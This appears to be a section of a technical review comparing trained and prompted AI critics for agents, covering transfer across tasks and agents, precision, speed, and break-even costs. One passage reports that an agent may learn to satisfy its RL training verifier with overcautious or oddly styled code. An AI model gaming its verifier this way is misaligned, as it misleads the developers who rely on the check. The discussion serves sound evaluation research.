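| Agent | No critic | Prompted Qwen3-4B | Prompted Kimi K3 | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
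| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

The trained critic Caddie raised the success rate of the agent it trained with by 25 points, more than doubling it. Without retraining, it also raised the success rate of Kimi K3, a far larger model, from 38.6% to 51.0%. Gains for agents it had not trained with were 9 to 13 points, between a third and a half of the original gain. Prompted critics made the two strongest agents worse, including when Kimi K3 served as its own critic.

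Without a critic, Kimi K3 scored oddly low, below the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Agents in the test had only 8,192 tokens of context, and their answers had to match a reference almost word for word. Some of Caddie's benefit may come from helping agents work within those limits, which would matter less in ordinary use.

The gains were smaller when agents had to search Wikipedia. A separate critic trained for this setting raised Qwen3-4B from 10.4% to 21.1%, but a prompted Kimi K3 critic raised it to 19.2%. The two larger Qwen agents gained less than one percentage point each, while Kimi K3 went from 20.1% to 26.3%.

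A third critic was trained on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and raised Qwen3-4B's score from 23.8% to 49.7%. It was trained on three of the six types of chore and tested on all six, so it may have carried over to some new chores, but the paper gives no separate scores for them.

Updating the agent can make a critic much less useful, even if the agent's size and family stay the same. Polezhaev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on MuSiQue with RL, which raised its score to 49.7% without a critic. The existing critic then added only 2 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent added 14. The agent had probably already learned much of what the old critic's feedback offered. Kimi K3 had not been trained this way, which may be why the old critic still helped it.

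### From search questions to customer service

Polezhaev and colleagues also tested the two MuSiQue critics on unseen tasks. DeepDive consists of difficult web-search questions. The τ³ benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, where the agent must follow company policy and change real records. The table shows success rates with Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, which was also new to Caddie.

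| Critic | DeepDive (64 tasks) | Retail (40 tasks) | Airline (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 50.3% | 74.4% |
| Prompted Qwen3-4B | 46.1% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
| Prompted Kimi K3 | 41.8% | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| Agent-RRM, trained | 48.4% | 44.1% | 49.4% |
| Caddie, supplied passages | 44.5% | 59.1% | 75.6% |
| Caddie, Wikipedia | 49.8% | 58.1% | 78.1% |

Both versions of Caddie raised success on retail tasks by about 8 points, although a prompted Kimi K3 critic did slightly better. On DeepDive, one version lowered success by 4 points and the other barely changed it. With the small Qwen3-4B agent, the Wikipedia version did better, raising success by 4 to 7 points on all three benchmarks.

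These test sets are too small to support firm conclusions. The gain from the new critic in the experiment with the retrained agent had a standard error of 2.35 points over 200 tasks. If results vary as much from task to task in these test sets, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points with 20 tasks, 10 with 40 and 8 with 64. None of Caddie's individual gains or losses in the table exceeds its margin. The paper's error bars are narrower because they reflect repeated runs of the same tasks, not the choice of tasks.

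Agent-RRM's 25-point drop on airline tasks does exceed the margin. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) built this critic by training Qwen3-8B to review finished work on search, mathematics and tool use. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the example reviews, each with an analysis, a critique and a score. On the critic's own benchmarks, a Qwen3-8B agent that revised its work after a critique improved from 29.0% to 35.5% on WebWalkerQA, a test of web navigation, and from 46.7% to 56.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Fan and colleagues don't report a second attempt without a critique, so some of that gain may come from trying again.

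In the customer-service test, Agent-RRM had to advise an agent in the middle of a task, so both the task and the kind of output were new. In one example, a customer asks about upgrading a camera, then decides to cancel the order instead. Agent-RRM reviews the agent's earlier steps, praises their sequence and notes a minor omission about the upgrade. The agent then hands the customer over to a human, although it could still have cancelled the order. With Caddie's advice, the agent cancels it.

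A retrospective like Agent-RRM's might be useful after the conversation, but the agent needed to know what to do next. The test can't separate the effects of the new task and the new role. Prompted Kimi K3 also did badly here, with a 12-point drop on airline tasks, so poor mid-task advice isn't limited to trained critics.

Some of Caddie's success in customer service again came from giving the agent exact instructions, often including the function to call and the order number to use. This can work on a new task, but Caddie is then acting as a second agent as much as a critic.

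### Training with a cheap model, advising an expensive one

Training a critic to advise a frontier model is expensive because the frontier model has to respond to every piece of advice. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate that training on 200 examples could take 32,000 calls to the model and cost thousands of dollars. They instead trained small open models to advise cheap models, then paired the same advisers with frontier models.

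| Task | Cheap model alone | With adviser | Frontier model alone | With same adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax calculations, accuracy | GPT-4.1 mini, 64.8% | 76.8% | GPT-5.2, 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Fixing bugs, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 19.1 | 14.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Translation from Kalamang, score | GPT-4o mini, 33.1 | 45.8 | GPT-5, 46.2 | 47.8 |

The tax adviser is closest to a reviewer, because it reads a model's first attempt and the model then revises that attempt. Before training, its advice lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy to 52.0%. After training, it helped GPT-5.2 more than it helped the model it had trained with. However, the test had only 25 cases, so the 18-point gain amounts to about five of them.

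The coding adviser, which gives advice every five steps, reduced Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 17% without lowering the share of bugs fixed. (The 24.6% reduction in the paper's abstract is for Gemini 2.5 Flash.) In one example, the untrained adviser wrote a long plan with a guess at the fix, while the trained one suggested searching the code for the name of the faulty property. That advice is useful to any model, and the adviser also reduced GPT-5's steps by an average of one out of eight. But every bug came from the same Python library, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to other code.

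The Kalamang results show why a stronger author may benefit less. GPT-4o mini knew little about translating Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, while GPT-5 could already do most of what the adviser had learned to help with. Claude Haiku 4.5, which started lower than GPT-5, gained 4.9 points from the same adviser. On ordinary competition mathematics, training an adviser gave no significant gain even for GPT-4o mini.

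A critic doesn't have to be better at the task than the model it critiques. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a model that solved 40% of competition mathematics problems raised a stronger model's score from 71.7% to 75%. This is weak evidence because the gain is only about two problems out of 60.

Asawa and colleagues found that advisers trained on one task left performance on unrelated tasks about the same. This makes an adviser safer to leave switched on, but it isn't evidence that the adviser's skill carries over. The researchers didn't compare their advisers with a strong prompted reviewer.

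### What seems to carry over

Advice about how to work seems to carry over better than knowledge of a particular subject or agent. A reviewer can notice that an agent is repeating a failed action, making a claim without evidence or ignoring a requirement, whether the job is fixing code or changing a flight.

Wang and colleagues provide some direct evidence. Their OpenHands critic did better than chance with both Claude agents only when it had also learned to recognise features such as looping, skipped tests and incomplete work. But a version trained on the same features with a looser definition of success scored 1.2 points below chance with Claude Opus 4.5.

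Even these warning signs can predict less in a new setting. On coding benchmarks, attempts with incomplete work or too little testing or debugging succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often. In real projects, the same features were less strongly and less consistently linked to whether developers kept the code. A user may be content with a partial fix and ask for the rest later.

CriticGPT's errors found in non-code answers also suggest that some reviewing skill is general, though that test had no prompted reviewer for comparison.

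Knowledge of facts and preferences carries over less widely. Asawa and colleagues trained an adviser to learn the review length each of several people preferred. It learned that a user called Matei wanted ten words, and it could pass this on to GPT-5 or Claude. But it would have to guess for a user who wasn't in its training data. A critic that has learned one company's coding style has the same problem at another company.

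Advice that suits one agent can be wrong for another. On DeepDive, Qwen3-4B tended to stop before it had enough evidence, and it succeeded most often when Caddie suggested a specific search. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and it did best when Caddie told it to finish. This comparison is only suggestive because the agents chose when to ask for help.

### Testing a critic before relying on it

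A team can find out which changes its critic tolerates by holding out tasks, authors and dates separately. For the web shop, the test sets might be:

| Test set | Tasks | Author agents | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | New bugs in familiar parts of the code | Seen in training | Before the cutoff |
| New tasks | Payment code, left out of training | Seen in training | Before the cutoff |
| New authors | New bugs in familiar parts of the code | Left out of training | Before the cutoff |
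| Later work | New bugs in familiar parts of the code | Seen in training | After the cutoff |

Each of the last three sets differs from the first in one respect, so if the critic fails on one of them, that difference is the likely cause. The new authors should include one that is clearly stronger than any in training. No bug should appear in both the training and test data, even with a different agent's patch. If the critic will also do a new job, such as advising during a run, that job needs its own test. Some developers already vary their tests in this way. PaperCritic's developers tested it on code, contracts and stories, and *Steer, Don't Solve* covers several programming languages and agents.

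The team should run the trained critic, its untrained starting model and the best prompted reviewer it can afford on every set. It can then calculate how much of the benefit of training survives:

share retained = (trained − untrained, new set) / (trained − untrained, familiar set)

Subtracting the untrained model's score matters because the new set may be harder, as it was for Singh and colleagues. On MuSiQue with supplied passages, Caddie's benefit over the prompted version of the same model was 23.6 points with the original agent, 16.6 points with Kimi K3 (70% of the original benefit), and 6.9 points with Qwen3-30B-A3B (29%). A critic that keeps most of its benefit may still be a bad choice if the prompted reviewer beats it on the new set.

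The number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. If results vary as much as they did in the Caddie experiment, a margin of error of 5 points requires about 170 tasks in each set.

Prompted reviewers need retesting too, because the provider may replace the underlying model while the prompt and the pass mark stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) distinguishes a general rise or fall in scores from a loss of the ability to tell good work from bad. A team can correct the first problem by moving the pass mark, but not the second.

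If a critic works well only on familiar cases, a team can still use it for those and send the rest to a stronger model. Huang and colleagues sent GPT-4 the half of cases where a judge was least confident. They estimated confidence from the judge's word probabilities, adjusted for those of the same model before it was trained as a judge. With JudgeLM as the judge, the average score over four tests rose from 69.7 to 77.5, close to the 78.9 GPT-4 scored alone, for half the API cost. The method depends on the critic being less confident on unfamiliar work, so a team should check that on its held-out sets too.

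## When is it worth training a dedicated reviewer?

Training a dedicated reviewer is worthwhile if it beats the best prompted reviewer that the same budget would buy, which is harder than beating the model it was trained from. Trained critics that have done this mostly won by raising fewer false objections, costing less or responding faster, and seldom by finding more faults.

### Fewer false objections to research papers

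The best evidence that a small critic can beat frontier models comes from scientific reviewing. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to look for reasons to doubt a paper's main claims. The model ignores novelty and clarity, which are more a matter of taste.

The PaperSound-23K dataset contains about 23,000 criticisms of 989 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2020 and 2023. Human reviewers wrote 62% of the criticisms and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 then labelled 27% of them as good, meaning that they rested on correct premises and raised at least a moderate concern about a main claim. Three experts also labelled 226 of the criticisms, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.60).

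SFT first trained the model to imitate the good criticisms. GRPO then used each review's F1 score as the reward. Precision was the share of the review's criticisms that were good, and recall was the share of the good reference criticisms that the review covered.

Removing any part of the reward made the critic worse. The F1 figures here are averages over papers, so they don't follow exactly from the other two columns.

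| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Without recall | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| Without the check for correct premises | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| Without the check for importance | 52.8 | 35.2 | 36.1 |

The reward also depended on a good checker. Ryu and colleagues trained a small model on about 16,000 of GPT-5.4's judgments to decide whether a criticism's premises were correct. When they used the untrained version of that model instead, the critic's F1 fell to 19.7. Much of the work in a project like this goes into building the reward rather than the critic itself.

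The next table compares the finished critic with its starting model and the two best frontier models. GPT-5.4 graded the reviews for the first three score columns, and Gemini 3.8 Flash regraded them for the last.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, second grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 | – |
| Qwen3-4B after SFT | 23.0 | 25.6 | 16.6 | – |
| PaperCritic-4B | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 | 44.4 |
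| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 | 33.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 | 33.1 |

Opus found far more of the known faults than PaperCritic did, but fewer than a third of Opus's criticisms were good. PaperCritic leads Opus by 6.0 points (95% interval 0.3 to 11.8) and DeepSeek by 5.8 points, though the interval for the DeepSeek comparison includes zero.

GPT-5.4 labelled the references, taught the checker and graded the results, so PaperCritic may have learned GPT-5.4's preferences. PaperCritic's lead was wider with the second grader, so the result doesn't depend on who grades the reviews. But the second grader used the same reference list, and GPT-5.2 had written 73% of the good criticisms on it. References chosen by experts would be a better test.

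An average test paper has about six good reference criticisms, so Opus covered four or five of them, but only two or three of its own eight criticisms counted as good. Part of this mismatch arises because one criticism can match several references. Ryu and colleagues suggest that frontier models make the right criticisms but add claims that the reviewed paper doesn't support. If so, a second pass that checks each claim might fix much of the problem without any training, but the study didn't include one.

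PaperCritic may have gained some of its precision by phrasing criticisms as requests for evidence, which are less likely to contain factual errors than accusations are. After RL, 72% of its criticisms contained the words "can you", compared with none after SFT.

The human test was small and didn't include Opus. Seven experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If the two reviewers were equally good, five or more of the seven would still prefer PaperCritic's 23% of the time.

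The critic's skill carried over well to papers from Nature journals but poorly to code. In these tests, Ryu and colleagues compared the critic only with its own earlier versions.

| Task | Starting model | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-family papers, F1 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
| Code review, F1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Legal contracts, F1 | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Stories, main problem found | 78% | 74% | 90% |

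SFT alone made the model worse on everything except papers. RL then raised its performance above the original level, but only 8.3% of the resulting critic's comments on code matched an issue that a human reviewer had raised. Some of the other comments may have been valid, since the test counts only issues that people noticed. Still, a critic trained on research papers should not be relied on to oversee unrelated work, such as running a web shop.

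### Cheap advice for coding agents

Gandhi and colleagues trained small critics to advise coding agents during a run. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the agent's work, checks for 12 kinds of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem, and adds a sentence or two of guidance. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the training examples as agents attempted 500 tasks. The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter critic with DPO, using pairs of critiques that Opus had picked as the best and worst of ten.

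The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B | Trained 4B | Trained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

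The better of the two trained critics added 5.6 to 16.0 points to what each agent solved alone. Training added 4.2 to 18.0 points, measured as the difference between the trained and untrained 4B critics. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers reported the better of the two intervals for each combination.

Training fixed some basic problems. The untrained 8-billion-parameter critic used the required format in only 43% of its outputs and invented shell commands in 19%. After SFT, the figures were 86% and zero. The critics had trained only on Python, and on 300 tasks in other languages the 8B critic added 2.0 points for each of two agents, or six tasks. (The paper's introduction gives a gain of 2.6 to 3.6 points, but its results table shows 2.0.)

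A prompted Opus 4.6 critic did far better than the small critics on the two agents it advised, but the combined cost of the agent and critic was higher.

| Critic | Qwen3-32B, solved | Cost per task | Qwen3-Next-80B, solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | $0.05 | 20.0% | $0.08 |
| Trained 8B | 13.8% | $0.04 | 25.2% | $0.03 |
| Opus 4.6, general guidance | 26.8% | $0.27 | 38.2% | $0.17 |
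| Opus 4.6, detailed advice | 40.6% | $0.34 | 48.0% | $0.24 |

With the trained critic's help, the Qwen3-Next agent needed fewer steps, which brought the total cost below that of running the agent alone. Opus with general guidance cost five to six times as much as the trained 8B critic, but each extra task it solves costs only one or two dollars. Opus is the better buy if fixing a bug is worth more than that, which it nearly always is.

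The quality of the advice explains much of the gap. In a sample of 132 critiques, a separate model judged 67% of Opus's guidance to be both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small critic's guidance after SFT. Most of the small critic's other advice pointed in the right direction but was too vague.

Opus did even better when allowed to give detailed advice, largely because the agents copied it. On one Django task, Opus wrote replacement code for a faulty checkbox function, and the agent's patch reproduced it. Gandhi and colleagues checked 50 tasks in which Opus gave advice every five steps. With detailed advice, the agent copied more than 30% of its final patch from Opus in 23 tasks, compared with one task when Opus gave only general guidance. The agent solved 32 of the 50 tasks with detailed advice and 22 without it.

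At that point a team might as well let Opus write the patch. In the study by Kwok and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified on its own, though with a different setup and probably at a higher cost per task. A small trained critic makes the most sense for a team that has to use a weak agent, for example because its code can't leave its own servers.

### A frontier model trained to review

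OpenAI trained its frontier coding model to review, so it didn't have to choose between a weak specialist and a strong generalist. Some of the improvement that Trębacz and colleagues report came from repository access and the ability to run code, which helped GPT-5 without any extra training.

Dedicated training improved the reviews further. When experienced engineers graded reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects, OpenAI found that comments from the trained model, GPT-5-Codex, were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

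Any team can give a prompted reviewer the same tools, so the gain from tools isn't a reason to train one. GPT-5-Codex also had extra training in writing code, so it's hard to say how much its review training contributed. CriticGPT's estimated 30-fold saving in pretraining compute doesn't help us estimate this, because it came from short programs and reviewers without tools.

OpenAI wanted precision above all because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Written out, its rule for when a comment is worth making is

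value = P(correct) × loss prevented − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability at which a comment is worthwhile:

minimum P(correct) = (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (loss prevented + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a crash in the shopping basket would cost the web shop $100, checking the reviewer's comment costs $10, and a false alarm costs another $20. The reviewer should comment if the probability that the problem is real is above 25% (30/120). For a small readability problem worth $15, the probability should be at least 86% (30/35).

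If false alarms cost $50 each, because developers who see too many start to skip the reviews, the minimum precision for the crash rises to 40%. The average comment from a reviewer with Opus 5's precision in the PaperCritic test, 29%, would then do more harm than good, while one from a reviewer with PaperCritic's 47% would still be useful. In that situation, it can be worth training a more precise reviewer even if it finds fewer faults.

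Telling a reviewer to report only what it's sure of can also raise precision, but it lowers recall. Trębacz and colleagues could instruct their models to report only critical, certain problems, as many findings as possible, or anything in between. Their newer trained model, GPT-5.1-Codex, had better precision and recall than GPT-5 with tools, although its base model was also newer.

In use, the reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes on its own, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes. The comments are evidently useful, but determining what training added would require the same figures for a prompted GPT-5.

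OpenAI also tested how much computation a review needs. It varied the new reviewer's token budget on problems that an earlier review model had found and people had confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. At low budgets, performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code, so cutting the budget too far is riskier for a team whose agents write most of its code. The test is somewhat easy, because a review model had already found every problem in it.

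Trębacz and colleagues advise against deploying the verifier from an agent's RL training as its reviewer. The training-time verifier should catch as many mistakes as possible and can see extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. The agent may also learn to satisfy the verifier with overcautious or oddly styled code. OpenAI therefore trains its reviewer as a separate task. A team that follows this advice has to pay for two training projects.

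### Speed

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin and the Windsurf code editor, wanted a button that finds bugs while the developer waits. Applied Compute's *Unlocking Real-Time Bug Detection at Cognition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model Cognition tried that was good enough, but it was too slow and expensive. Cognition and Applied Compute trained an open model to replace it.

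Speed mattered because in 60% of 538 uses of an early version, the developer had moved on to something else within ten seconds. The researchers first trained the model only to find bugs, then added a penalty for slow reviews based on how many developers would have moved on by the time the review finished. When they trained for both goals from the start, the model became fast but shallow.

Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing SWE-Check* that the finished model is about ten times as fast as the frontier alternative. On held-out tasks from its training pipeline, its F1 gap to Opus 4.6 fell from 0.09 to zero. On bugs from Cognition's own code, which it had never seen, the gap fell only from 0.49 to 0.29. Both accounts come from companies with a product to sell, but both companies are open about that weakness.

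False alarms were a problem here too. The team first aimed for F1, and the model flagged many harmless changes. It switched to a more general score,

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

with β = 0.5, which favours precision. The reward for each review was then a simple approximation, ½ × precision + recall. It looks as if this favours recall, but the approximation depends on where the model starts. The weights imply an initial recall of about a third of its precision. From the same starting point, ordinary F1 would have given precision only an eighth of recall's weight.

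Not every improvement came from training. Testers complained about false bug reports that the model could have avoided by looking up a variable's definition, so the team gave it a lookup tool and trained it again. A prompted reviewer could use the same tool.

### A break-even calculation

The gain from replacing a prompted reviewer with a trained one is

gain = N × (s + d × v) − T

where N is the number of reviews, s is the saving per review, d is the number of extra tasks solved per review, v is the value of each and T is the cost of training. If the prompted reviewer solves more tasks, d is negative. The trained reviewer breaks even after

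N = T / (s + d × v)

Suppose the web shop spends $30,000 on data, computing and staff time to train a reviewer. A prompted review costs $1.20 and a trained one costs $0.20, so the trained reviewer saves $1 per review. The shop runs 5,000 reviews a month, and each extra solved task is worth $50.

| Extra tasks solved per 100 reviews | Gain per review | Reviews to break even | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
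| 1 more | $1.50 | 20,000 | 4 |
| Same number | $1.00 | 30,000 | 6 |
| 1 fewer | $0.50 | 60,000 | 12 |
| 2 fewer | $0.00 | Never | – |

A drop of two percentage points in the success rate cancels the saving, and most experiments in this field couldn't detect a difference that small. With Qwen3-32B, Gandhi and colleagues' trained 8B critic saves about $0.23 per task compared with Opus but solves 13 fewer tasks in 100. If a solved task is worth $50, choosing the trained critic would lose more than $6 per task on average.

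The training cost is a guess, and actual costs vary widely. Gandhi and colleagues trained their critics on eight GPUs. Hu and Chong's RL stage took 533 hours on 128 GPUs, which would cost about $136,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

A trained reviewer can't save more per review than the prompted review costs, and some prompted reviews are very cheap. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports average costs per review of 8.6 cents with Claude Opus 5.5, 3.2 cents with Sonnet 5.5 and half a cent with Haiku 5.5. At the Opus price, a trained reviewer that cost nothing to run would need about 350,000 reviews to recover $30,000. Compared with Anthropic's product, which costs $15 to $25 per review, it would need at most 2,000, but it would have to match a team of agents.

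The cheap reviews weren't very good. Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes a review tool, tested patches that passed a benchmark's tests but failed stricter ones. Every model accepted at least 45% of them at every effort setting. More than half of these patches may have been acceptable under the original bug report, so the reviewers' true failure rate is uncertain. Raising the effort still helped. Haiku accepted 78% of these patches at low effort and 51% at high effort, where it cost about 8% as much as Opus at medium effort. Haiku at high effort is therefore worth trying before paying to train a reviewer.

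### When training pays and when prompting does

High volume is the strongest argument for training, because it spreads the fixed cost over more reviews. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. At that rate, $1 million of training adds less than three cents to each review over a year. Few other companies have that volume, but they can buy access to a model that is already trained. OpenAI launched GPT-5-Codex in its API at the same price as GPT-5, so customers paid nothing extra for the training.

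The task also has to stay the same for long enough to justify the training. PaperCritic answers one narrow question about one kind of document. If an agent switched from fixing bugs to issuing refunds, its trained reviewer would need new training data, whereas a prompt is much easier to change. Changes to the agent matter too, since Caddie lost most of its benefit when only its agent was retrained.

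The cost of training a reviewer depends on how much the labels cost. Cognition trained its model on bugs that open-source developers had later fixed, and coding verifiers can use hidden tests. Labels from either source are nearly free once the pipeline exists. If an expert has to spend an hour on every example, labeling 5,000 examples could cost more than years of prompted reviews.

Training suits a reviewer that has to respond quickly and comment sparingly, but it's less suited to faults that take a lot of knowledge to recognise. A small model can learn to check its premises or stop inventing commands, but it can't easily match Opus's knowledge of Django. In both studies that compared them, Opus found more known faults or solved more tasks than the small critic.

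Private code seems like a good reason to train a dedicated reviewer, but only if the team trains it on that code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that review agents did up to 25.5% worse on one large company's private code than on open-source projects, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the wider project. But Cognition's trained model did worst, relative to Opus, on this kind of code. Giving a prompted reviewer notes about the project may be simpler than training.

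A team with only a few hundred reviews a month should work on the prompt. In the same study, instructions that encouraged the reviewer to explore the code improved bug detection by up to 5.8% and cost 10% more. Using several agents improved it by 4.7% but cost more than five times as much. Finer scoring of the kind Kwok and colleagues used is another option that needs no training.

### When a better base model arrives

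A prompted reviewer improves whenever its provider releases a better model. The best review agent in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* caught 47.7% of bugs with a model from February 2026 and 71.9% with one from July, a gain of almost five points a month. At that pace, a trained critic that starts ten points ahead of the best prompted reviewer would lose its lead in about two months.

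The team can retrain on a newer base model, and the second round should be cheaper because the data, reward and tests already exist. Retraining still delays the break-even point. For example, the web shop's trained reviewer that solves one fewer task per 100 reviews would break even after 24 months instead of 12 if the shop spent another $10,000 on retraining every six months. Singh and colleagues' study of ageing judges suggests that retraining on newer answers is worthwhile, but it didn't test whether the retrained judges kept up with a frontier model.

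It makes sense to build the test set first. The team needs it anyway to choose a prompted reviewer, and can try every new model on it before deciding whether to train a dedicated one. If the best prompted reviewer is good enough but too slow or too expensive, its reviews can serve as the first training examples, as long as the model's terms of use allow it.
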